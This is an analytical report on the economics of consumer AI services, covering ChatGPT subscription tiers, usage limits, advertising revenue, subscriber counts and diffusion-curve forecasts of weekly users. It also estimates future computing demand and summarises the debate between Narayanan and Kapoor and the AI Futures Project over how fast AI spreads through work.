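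OpenAI then added a cheap plan, ChatGPT Go, which started in India in August 2025 and became available worldwide on 16 January 2026, at $8 a month in the United States and at local prices in some other countries. It gave subscribers ten times as many messages, uploads and images as the free version, but only with the fast Instant model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) presents the plan as a way to widen access and calls it the company's fastest-growing. Limiting Go subscribers to a light model also reduces the cost of serving them.

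In April 2026, agents led OpenAI to fill the gap between $20 and $200. The number of people using Codex each week had gone from two million to three million in under a month. OpenAI introduced a $100 plan that it called best for "longer, high-effort Codex sessions", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI launches $100/month ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy Codex users*. Competition was another likely reason, since Anthropic already sold a $100 plan to the same programmers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) gives the standard Codex allowances, from which the last column follows:

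| Plan | Monthly price | Codex use, relative to Plus | Price for one Plus-sized allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Pro, $100 | $100 | 5 | $20 |
| Pro, $200 | $200 | 20 | $10 |

The $100 plan gave no bulk discount on Codex use, apart from a launch offer that doubled its allowance until the end of May. The $200 plan cost half as much per unit of use, so it still favoured the heaviest users.

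OpenAI stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions on 10 September after a surge in demand for GPT-6 Astra, Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*. Sales resumed on 30 September at the same price, but with about half the previous usage allowance, measured at the prices OpenAI charges developers. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the lower allowance to "our increasingly efficient models". Existing subscribers were to keep the old allowance only until 29 October. The timing of the surge also shows that Astra was available early enough to have contributed to the late-summer jump in weekly users.

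At the same time, OpenAI launched a $500 plan that includes its fastest replies (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). After complaints, it announced on 29 October that it was dropping the planned cut and doubling the limits on all three Pro plans. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux telling $200 subscribers that their agent use would "stay the same". For those still on the old allowance, the doubling probably only offset the halving.

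The $20 Plus plan now also covers heavier work. On 2 December, OpenAI extended its "dots" to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as proactive assistants that take on continuing jobs, such as watching apartment listings or looking for a cheaper internet deal. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which uses almost no computing while its user is asleep, a dot may run all night. If many Plus subscribers give their dots a lot to do, far more subscribers will cost OpenAI as much as only heavy users did before.

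### Charging for use

Metered billing removes the buffet problem by charging for each token. In early April 2026, OpenAI switched Codex pricing for business customers from per message to per token, according to The Decoder. Some large customers now pay in dollars per million tokens (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)*), and others pay in credits bought from OpenAI.

Personal plans combine the two systems. A subscriber pays a flat fee for an allowance and, once it runs out, can buy credits for Codex, ChatGPT Work and a few other tools. Ordinary chat is not metered. According to The Decoder, companies across the industry are pricing chat and agents separately. Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, introduced daily and weekly quotas in March 2026 and charged developer prices for usage beyond them.

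OpenAI tells business customers that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 a month per developer, with wide variation. That amount includes OpenAI's profit, so it overstates the cost of the computing. Even so, a programmer who used Codex that much on a $20 subscription would get a large discount.

Customers on metered pricing also pay more for faster replies. A token costs twice the standard rate in "Fast" mode and normally six times the standard rate in "Ultrafast" mode. Faster replies need more chips for the same number of tokens, so some surcharge would make sense even without a shortage. The surcharge gives customers who can wait a reason to choose the standard speed, which leaves capacity for others.

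### Advertising

Most users pay nothing, so OpenAI has begun to earn money from them through advertising. In January 2026, it announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free and Go plans, but not on Plus or the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after launch and were available in more than 40 countries by the end of August.

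An annualized figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI was probably earning around $83 million a month from ads and had not yet earned $1 billion. The annual rate works out to about a dollar for each of its billion weekly users. The amount per person who sees ads must be higher, because that billion includes paying subscribers and people in countries without ads. Still, an American on the Go plan pays $96 a year in fees, as much as OpenAI earns from showing ads to almost a hundred average users.

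Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of serving free users at about $4 billion in 2025. Ads at the August rate would cover a quarter of that, and the number of users has grown since. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI claims that ads will bring in $100 billion by 2030. If that means revenue in a single year, ad sales would have to more than triple every year from August 2026. Anthropic had ruled out ads in its chatbot as of April.

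Advertising can make heavy free users profitable. Under a flat fee, each extra message only adds to the provider's costs, but with ads it also gives the provider another chance to earn revenue. OpenAI would then have less reason to limit free chat, and computing demand from free users could grow with the advertising market.

### How many people pay

In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers among about 900 million weekly users, or 5.6 percent. By December, OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, or 8.3 percent. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* and ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) both take the December figure from Bloomberg, and DoNews reports that OpenAI gave it at a press briefing about personal agents. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI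 Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) cites Business Insider's report of what appears to be the same briefing, so all three articles seem to rest on one statement by the company.

The two percentages are not comparable because the December total includes business plans and the February total does not (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI had over 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them brings the February total to 59 million, so the comparable rise is from 6.6 to 8.3 percent of weekly users.

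OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between consumers and businesses. If the share of consumers who pay had stayed at 5.6 percent, there would be 67 million consumer subscribers and 33 million business users, and the number of business users would have nearly quadrupled since February. That is possible for a fast-growing product, but it seems more likely that the share of consumers who pay has risen.

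Some of the new subscribers may pay very little. eWeek quotes OpenAI as saying that January and February 2026 were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers, and Go became available worldwide in mid-January. An $8 subscriber counts the same as a $500 one, so the number of subscribers can double without revenue doubling, and it is a poor guide to how much computing they use.

### What free use shows about value

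Using a free service shows only that it seemed worth the time, so economists need another way to measure how much people value it. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it.

Collis and Brynjolfsson ran online experiments in which people chose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. Users wanted $98 on average. The researchers multiplied this by the number of American adults who used generative AI:

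$98 × 82 million users × 12 months ≈ $96 billion

(The small difference from $97 billion comes from rounding.)

A ChatGPT subscriber pays for the difference between the paid plan and the free one. This helps explain why people would want $98 to give up AI for a month when roughly nineteen in twenty ChatGPT users would not pay $20 for a subscription. Someone who values the free version at $60 a month and Plus at $75 gains only $15 by upgrading, so a $20 subscription isn't worth it. ChatGPT also competes with free versions of Gemini and other services, whereas the experiment asked people to give up all generative AI.

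The method tends to produce high values because people usually demand more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A few high answers can also raise the average well above what most users would accept. If one user in ten wanted $800 and the other nine wanted $20, the average would be $98. And the experiment covered Americans, while the paying share is measured among people worldwide, many of whom would find $20 a large sum.

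Even on a cautious reading, consumers get a good deal of value that providers do not collect. This matters for computing demand because providers can pay for chips only with revenue or investors' money. A tenth of the estimated surplus would be $9.7 billion, more than OpenAI spent to serve all its users in 2025. But to collect it, providers would have to make the free versions worse or charge for them, and many people would switch to a competitor or stop using these services.

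Companies can also take away free use more easily than paid use. In October 2026, for example, Google restricted people without a subscription to its smallest Gemini model. Anyone forecasting free use therefore has to predict what companies will be willing to give away as well as what people want.

### Three prices

The price of AI can mean the price of a token, a subscription or a finished task, and they have moved differently.

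The price per token for a model of fixed quality has fallen steeply. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was half the price of Claude 2, although both were better than the models they replaced. Subscription prices have mostly stayed the same. ChatGPT Plus launched at $20, and companies have added cheaper and more expensive plans instead of changing that price. The $20 bought priority access to a single chatbot in 2023 and now buys an assistant that works around the clock.

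The price of a finished task depends on how many tokens the model uses:

price of a task = tokens used × price per token

If a new model costs half as much per token but works through three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 percent more. OpenAI's rate cards allow a comparison for Codex. The last column gives OpenAI's approximate averages for customers who still pay by the message:

| Model | Credits per million input tokens | Credits per million output tokens | Average credits per message |
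|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 500 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50 | 250 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 250 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 1,250 | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 1,000 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about one and a half times as much per message. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the price per token fell by a fifth and the price per message by 44 percent. Either the newer model uses fewer tokens per message, or more of its input is text it has already processed, and the price per token for such text fell by 60 percent. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because people may give harder work to more expensive models.

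Stored input makes agents much cheaper to run. The task in the earlier example has 40 steps, each with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With GPT-6.2 Sol, it would cost 60 credits if none of the input were stored. If 95 percent were stored, at 2.5 credits per million tokens, the task would cost about 15 credits, which is at the top of OpenAI's range of 2 to 15 for a typical task.

The table also helps to check OpenAI's argument for halving the $200 plan's allowance. If developer prices moved in line with these credits, half the money would buy as many tokens from GPT-6 Sol as the full amount had bought from GPT-5.6 Sol. Subscribers who used Sol would then have lost nothing, but those who had subscribed for Astra would have got half as much of it, in effect doubling its price.

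### When cheaper tokens need more chips

A fall in the price of tokens can raise or lower the demand for chips, depending on how strongly people respond. Price elasticity measures this response:

elasticity = percentage rise in use ÷ percentage fall in price

Suppose a more efficient model halves both the computation per token and the price per token. If elasticity stays the same at every price, the number of tokens rises by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity, and each token needs half as much computing:

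| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as many | no change |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 2 times as much |

When greater efficiency lowers prices, total computing rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If a provider instead halves its prices by accepting a lower profit, each token needs as much computing as before, so any extra use raises the demand for chips.

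The evidence on price elasticity is mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of less than 0.1. But more expensive models are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. The comparison also shows how users choose among models, not how total use responds when all models get cheaper.

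Estimating elasticity from growth over time gives a much higher number. Epoch AI's proxies for token demand grew tenfold a year while the supply of computing grew 3.4-fold, so computation per token may have fallen by about two-thirds a year. If prices fell at the same rate and this alone caused the growth in demand, elasticity would be about 2.1. That is surely too high, because models also improved and more people learned to use them. The true value could be above or below 1.

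The effect of cheaper computing on demand probably differs between chat and agents. Text chat on ChatGPT is already free and unlimited, so cheaper tokens give people little reason to send more messages. Efficiency gains there should mostly reduce the need for chips, unless OpenAI uses them for larger models or longer reasoning. Subscribers who run agents up to their weekly limits would immediately use more if the limits rose. If a provider halved the computation per token and doubled the limits, these subscribers would need as much computing as before. At lower prices, businesses would also give agents work that is not worth the cost today.

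### Limits or higher prices

Heim expected AI companies to raise prices eventually, despite their preference for limits. OpenAI's pause on $200 subscriptions in September fits this preference. The company had more buyers than it could serve, and it turned buyers away for nearly three weeks instead of raising the price.

A company competing for users may prefer usage limits to price increases. The Decoder calls higher prices risky for the leading providers because customers can easily switch. Raising the price of the $20 plan would also charge every subscriber more, including the light users who are already profitable, while a limit restricts only heavy users. And a company that expects new chips within months may not want to raise prices now and lose people who would be good customers for years.

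The case for higher prices is that usage limits are set without regard to what the work is worth. Suppose a provider can serve ten more units of work, and two subscribers each want all ten. One is repairing a shop's payment system, and each unit is worth $10 to her. The other is making variations on a party invitation, and each unit is worth 20 cents to him. An equal limit gives them five units apiece, worth $51 in total. At a price of $1 a unit, the first subscriber buys all ten, worth $100. The provider also earns $10 towards new chips and learns how much people want at that price, which it could not observe under a limit. But willingness to pay also depends on income, so a bank's trivial request can be served ahead of a student's important one.

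Tech Brew, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes raising prices as the first or only remedy when demand grows faster than infrastructure, as it did with railways and the early internet. Chip owners raised their rental prices sharply in 2026. Consumer services kept their existing prices but introduced expensive plans, sold credits and offered less for the same fee on new $200 subscriptions. Epoch AI expected in May that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from the largest models, while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the forecast of higher prices, though a better model could cost more without any shortage. Google restricted free users to Flash-Lite, which fits the expected move to smaller models.

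## What growth curves can say about future use

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then growth speeds up, and it slows again as fewer potential users remain. A forecaster can fit such a curve to past user counts and extend it to predict future ones. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models proposed in the literature for such forecasts. The two best known are the logistic curve and the Bass model.

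### The logistic curve

users at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the saturation level, the number of users at which the curve flattens. The growth constant r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the service reaches half of K. At any moment, the percentage growth rate is r × (1 − users ÷ K). If r is 1 per year, a service grows at a rate of 90 percent a year when it has a tenth of its eventual users, 50 percent when it has half and 10 percent when it has nine-tenths. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the number of people joining each month rises until the service reaches half of K.

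On a logistic curve, the ratio of current users to people who have yet to join, users ÷ (K − users), grows by the same factor every year. This makes the ratio useful for calculations by hand.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass added a reason why people join. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) (the journal misprinted the title), he assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write the model as

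dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The first bracket is the share still to come. The second is the rate at which those people adopt, and it has two parts: p, the rate at which people adopt independently, and qF, the effect of imitation, which grows as more people have the product. With p at zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve.

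*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and an eventual market of 16 million units. At launch, people adopt at a rate of 10 percent a year. Once half the market has the product, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 30 percent a year. Sales peak after ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q), or about 2.8 years.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when applied to historical data. He also made a long-range forecast for colour television sets. But a household that bought a colour television in 1969 remained a buyer for ever, whereas someone who used ChatGPT last month may not be a weekly user today. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model that subtracts people who stop. If users leave at a rate μ and p is small,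 the number of users settles at

level = m × (1 − μ ÷ q)

where m is the number of people who might use the service. With q at 0.9 and μ at 0.3, the level is two-thirds of m. If the company halves the rate at which people leave, the level rises to five-sixths of m, although the service appeals to no one new. The saturation level of a weekly count therefore depends partly on how well the service keeps its users.

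### Two curves through the same points

This example, which is not a forecast, uses OpenAI's figures of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users on 27 February 2026 and 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, the date IT之家 gives for Adam Fry's statement. A logistic curve can pass through both points for any saturation level above 1.2 billion.

If the number of users levels off at 2 billion, the ratio of users to people yet to join was 0.9 ÷ 1.1 = 0.82 in February and 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 in November. That is a 1.83-fold rise in 248 days, or 2.44-fold a year. At that rate, the ratio would reach 1.5 × 2.44² = 8.9 by November 2028, which corresponds to 1.8 billion users. If the number levels off at 5 billion instead, the ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.32 over the same 248 days, or 1.71-fold a year. It would then reach 0.92 by November 2028, which corresponds to 2.4 billion users.

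| Saturation level | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.57 billion | 1.80 billion | 1.96 billion |
| 3 billion | 1.68 billion | 2.13 billion | 2.70 billion |
| 5 billion | 1.75 billion | 2.40 billion | 3.64 billion |

The curves in the top and bottom rows differ by less than 200 million users after one year, but by 1.7 billion after four. OpenAI usually reports its total in steps of 100 million, and the two curves don't differ by that much until about July 2027, so its announcements before then can hardly show which curve is closer to the actual number.

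The forecast also depends on the date of the second point, which is uncertain by five weeks. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) already gives 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September. If the curve that levels off at 5 billion has to reach 1.2 billion on that day instead, its value for November 2028 rises by 300 million, from 2.4 to 2.7 billion.

### Why early data say so little about the level

At a tenth of its saturation level, a logistic curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, which never levels off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about where growth will stop, so small errors in the data greatly change the estimated saturation level. For some families of curves, even perfect early data might not reveal that level.

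According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, some researchers distrust any estimate of the saturation level made before the curve's midpoint. This advice is hard to apply to ChatGPT, because a forecaster has to know the level to tell whether the curve has passed its midpoint. If the level is 2 billion, ChatGPT passed the midpoint in August 2026. If it is 5 billion, the midpoint is still about two years away.

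Fitted curves also tend to underestimate the final level of adoption. *Forecasting* warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, each 10 percent rise in the observed number of adopters went with a 5 percent rise in the estimated size of the market, so the estimate kept rising as the data approached it. The same rise in adopters went with a 10 percent fall in q, the estimate of imitation.

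Real markets can grow for reasons the model leaves out, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model itself, and the estimates drifted in much the same way. In conditions like those of real marketing data, the fitted model could underestimate market size by 20 percent and overestimate imitation by 30 percent. In data on six innovations, making the model more flexible by adding parameters increased the drift. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* also reports that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the adoption curve is skewed differently, so a forecaster can't simply add 20 percent to the estimated market size.

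Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the size of the market from a source other than sales data, such as a survey of what people intend to buy, and using the sales data only to estimate p and q. They also note that by the time a company has enough data for a good estimate, it has already made its most important investments. AI companies likewise have to invest in data centres before they have enough data to estimate demand well.

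### What could set the level

Outside information narrows the range somewhat for ChatGPT. Roughly six billion people use the internet, but more than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Excluding them and young children leaves a little over four billion people who could use it. (TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) equates a billion weekly users with one in eight people online, but with six billion people online, it is about one in six.)

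The saturation level is then a product of three numbers:

level = people who could use ChatGPT × share who use any AI service weekly × share of those who use ChatGPT

In the Ipsos survey of March 2026, half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. Thirty-one percent of adults had used ChatGPT, or 62 percent of those who had used any AI service. If four billion people used AI at the same rates, ChatGPT would have 1.24 billion weekly users, about what OpenAI reports now. If 90 percent of the four billion used AI every week and 80 percent of those users used ChatGPT, it would have 2.9 billion.

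People who refuse to use AI account for much of the difference between these results, and nobody knows how many of them will change their minds. According to NORC, the share of American adults who never use AI fell by a quarter in 2025, which means many earlier holdouts were not firm refusers. Rivals matter less than they would for cars or refrigerators, because someone who starts using Gemini can keep using ChatGPT. But someone who gets everything they need from their phone's built-in assistant may no longer use ChatGPT every week.

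A level of 5 billion would require nearly everyone online outside China, including small children, to use ChatGPT every week. It is useful as an extreme case but not as a prediction, unless OpenAI gains access to China or many more people come online. Duplicate accounts could also make the reported total level off above the number of people using ChatGPT. If the count is 15 percent too high, 2.9 billion people would appear as 3.3 billion users.

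### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI hoped to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In late July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was still just short of that number, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally.

OpenAI's target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 was reasonable given what the company could see that autumn. According to TNW, weekly users doubled in eight months, from about 400 million in February to 800 million in October. At that pace, ChatGPT would have reached a billion around the turn of the year. But growth had slowed since July. Extending a straight line through the July and October figures gives 870 to 950 million users at the end of December, depending on when in October ChatGPT reached 800 million. The actual number was probably around 850 million, so the target was about 18 percent too high.

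The next table shows what a forecaster would have concluded at each date by drawing a logistic curve through three of the figures then available. Three points determine the curve completely, so they can't also be used to test whether it fits.

| Date of forecast | Weekly users, in millions | Implied saturation level |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | 100 (Nov 2023), 350 (Nov 2024), 700 | about 2 billion |
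| End of February 2026 | 700 (July 2025), 800 (Oct 2025), 900 | 0.93–1.07 billion |
| Late July 2026 | 700 (July 2025), 900 (Feb 2026), 990 | 1.1 billion |
| Early November 2026 | 900 (Feb 2026), 1,000 (Aug 2026), 1,200 | none |

In July 2025, the curve would have supported OpenAI's target, since it projected 980 million users for the end of the year. By February 2026, the level at which the curve flattens had fallen by about half, to little more than the 900 million users ChatGPT already had. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe this pattern, in which the estimated level is close to the last observation. In late July 2026, a forecaster using the curve would have expected ChatGPT to stop growing at around 1.1 billion users, but it passed that number within about two months.

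The figures for November have no implied level because growth had sped up. Percentage growth on a logistic curve can only fall, so no logistic curve passes through all three points. A forecaster would have had to drop the model, ignore one of the figures or assume that a new phase of growth had begun. *Forecasting* describes a similar case from the early months of COVID-19 in the United States, when cumulative infections followed one S-curve and then a second on top of it. A forecast based only on the first curve would have put the final total far too low.

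The latest figures could change the conclusion again. DoNews reports that OpenAI gave the total as more than 1.2 billion in early December, the same rounded number as on 29 September. If the true number was 1.2 billion in September and between 1.2 and 1.3 billion in December, the annualized growth rate over those nine weeks was between zero and 57 percent.

ChatGPT's missed target is better evidence that its growth was uneven than that it was running out of people to reach, since it gained 200 million users by the end of September. Still, it was fair in July for TNW to call the miss the first real sign that even the leader in consumer AI was having trouble meeting its own forecasts, and to add that growth is much harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million.

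To score a forecast, we also need to know exactly which measure it used. TNW says that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, about two months before it reached a billion weekly users. A forecast of "a billion users" by July would therefore have been correct only if it meant monthly users.

Few other forecasts have both a date and a number to check. Two appeared earlier in connection with the launch of ChatGPT and with Anthropic's orders for chips:

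| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guess in the OpenAI staff bet, for one week after launch | 100,000 users | over 1 million in five days | more than tenfold too low |
| OpenAI's target for the end of 2025 | 1 billion weekly users | about 850 million | 18 percent too high |
| Anthropic's growth plan, at the end of March 2026 | about $16 billion in annualized revenue | $30 billion | nearly half too low |

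All three forecasts came from people with access to the companies' own data, or at least to the product before its release. The errors went in both directions, so there is no simple correction for a company's optimism or caution. The sample is also biased, because wrong forecasts make better news stories than right ones.

Some forecasts can't be checked because people act on them. *The Bass Model In Action* reports that in 1980 the US Department of Energy used the Bass model to forecast sales of solar batteries, choosing p and q with the help of a survey of home builders. The department concluded that the technology wasn't yet good enough for buyers to recommend it and postponed its large-scale introduction, so nobody can say how well the batteries would have sold. Similarly, a provider that expects slow growth and orders few chips may later have to turn users away, which makes the forecast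 look right.

### Changes that the curves leave out

Both models describe the spread of one fixed product, but ChatGPT, which began as a text chatbot in 2022, now also searches the web, makes images and runs agents. Each addition can raise the saturation level by attracting people who had no use for the earlier version. Langrené and colleagues describe a model for products that come in generations, where each generation brings its own additional adopters. It would suit ChatGPT better, but a forecaster would have to know how many people the next version will attract before OpenAI releases it.

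Prices cause a similar difficulty. In an extended Bass model, lower prices and more advertising speed up adoption but don't change the eventual number of adopters. That assumption is doubtful for ChatGPT, because some free users would leave for good if they had to pay.

Usage limits can also flatten a curve while unmet demand keeps growing. A model fitted to that curve would then underestimate how many people will eventually use the service, because the slowdown came from a shortage of chips.

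Promotion inside other products adds users in jumps. A chatbot might have 100 million users and be gaining 5 million a month. If its owner then puts a button for it in a messaging app with a billion users, and a tenth of them press it in the first week, the chatbot doubles its users without anyone recommending it to a friend. A Bass model fitted across the jump would probably show very strong imitation followed by saturation, and both conclusions would be wrong. Meta AI and Gemini have grown partly this way, so their past growth is a weak basis for fitting either model.

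More complicated curves are unlikely to solve these problems. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001), a review of the evidence, concludes that simpler diffusion models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that no single model is best for every product. It also finds that forecasts with a fixed saturation level estimated from the data are hard to improve on, so ChatGPT's erratic results do not mean that some other method would have done well. Short-term forecasts are, according to the review, a good test of whether a model is appropriate. A forecaster can write down what each curve predicts for the next few announcements and drop the curves that get them wrong. This test would have ruled out the July 2026 curve by the end of September.

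### From users to computing demand

The following calculation combines growth in users with the other three factors in computing demand. It compares November 2028 with November 2026 for consumer use of ChatGPT. Its ranges are assumptions based on figures from earlier sections.

In the two illustrative curves, the number of users grows 1.5- to 2-fold. The starting point for use per person is a user who sends 26 chat messages a week at 6,400 tokens each. Three percent of users also give an agent one 40-step task a week, which takes 1.04 million tokens. On average, each user makes 27 requests and uses about 198,000 tokens a week.

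In the low case, these habits stay the same. In the high case, 20 percent of users give agents five such tasks a week, and everyone chats as much as before. The average user then accounts for 66 requests and 1.2 million tokens a week, about six times as many tokens as now.

Computation per token is likely to fall. If it drops by about two-thirds a year, the rate that Epoch AI's growth estimates imply, it will be 12 percent of today's level after two years. If larger models and longer contexts cancel much of the improvement, it might only halve in that time.

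| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | × 1.5 | × 2 | 1.3 |
| Requests per user | × 1 | × 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Tokens per request | × 1 | × 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Computation per token | × 0.12 | × 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Computing demand | × 0.18 | × 6.1 | 34 |

Demand in 2028 could therefore be less than a fifth of today's or six times as high, even though the number of users rises in both cases.

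It is unlikely that every factor will be at its lowest or highest at once. If the errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, on a logarithmic scale. Requests per user and tokens per request both depend on how far agents spread, so they count as one source of error with a sixfold range:

ln(overall range) = √((ln 1.33)² + (ln 6.1)² + (ln 4.2)²) ≈ 2.3

This gives a tenfold range, from about a third of today's demand to a little over three times as much. The same formula shows how much the range would narrow if a forecaster knew one of the factors in advance:

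| Known in advance | Remaining range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2-fold |
| Number of users | 10.0-fold |
| Computation per token | 6.2-fold |
| Tokens per user | 4.3-fold |

A perfect forecast of the number of users would barely narrow the range of forecasts for future use, even if the number of users were much more uncertain. If that number could either stay at 1.2 billion or grow exponentially to 2.8 billion, knowing it would narrow the range only from 11.7-fold to 10-fold.

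The errors may not be independent, though. A large fall in computation per token would probably come with a large rise in tokens per user, because providers could offer more agent use for the same subscription price. These changes would partly cancel out, making extreme outcomes less likely.

The high case for agents may also be too low. OpenAI's "dots" can work day and night, and if only 5 percent of users had one that completed six 40-step tasks a day, the average number of tokens per user would rise twelvefold. If the tenfold yearly growth in tokens that Epoch AI estimated continued for two years, total tokens would rise a hundredfold, or fiftyfold per user if the number of users doubled. That growth rate comes from totals that include businesses and search summaries, so it is a poor forecast for ChatGPT alone. Still, a fiftyfold rise per user is eight times the high case in the table,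 while assuming saturation at 5 billion users instead of 2 billion changes the number of users in 2028 by only a third.

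## What consumer use shows about the spread of AI through work and the economy

More than a billion people use consumer AI services. Researchers mostly accept the same figures for how many people use AI, but they disagree sharply about whether it is spreading rapidly through the economy.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over a long time. A later guide to the essay, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the first three with a language model, a code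 editor that uses it, and a person making a simple app.

A company can now give a new model to hundreds of millions of people as soon as it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "deployment" and think it has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations still have to change. They point out that air traffic control runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

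People can also use AI widely without producing much more. If a planning office takes six months to approve a building, an architect who uses AI to draw it in half the time finishes the project only a little sooner. In a lawsuit, both sides may use AI to write longer filings, and neither gains an advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. They point out that a social network is of little use until a person's friends join, that Netflix required a subscription, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work. These criticisms are sound. They add that ChatGPT's growth then slowed sharply, with 200 million users a year later, but that slowdown did not last. ChatGPT went from almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024 to 1.2 billion two years later.

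### The case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Much of their evidence came from hospitals and courts, where an institution had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor can use a chatbot without any of these steps, typing in a treatment plan and asking what is missing, whether or not the hospital has approved the chatbot.

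The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The gap is so wide that it must come mostly from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

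The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The 79 percent probably includes many people who used AI only occasionally. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) later found that only half of the workers who research laws and precedents used AI regularly for that task.

Researchers also disagree about how much hours of use matter. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. A government adviser could change a country's trade policy after a single conversation with a chatbot.

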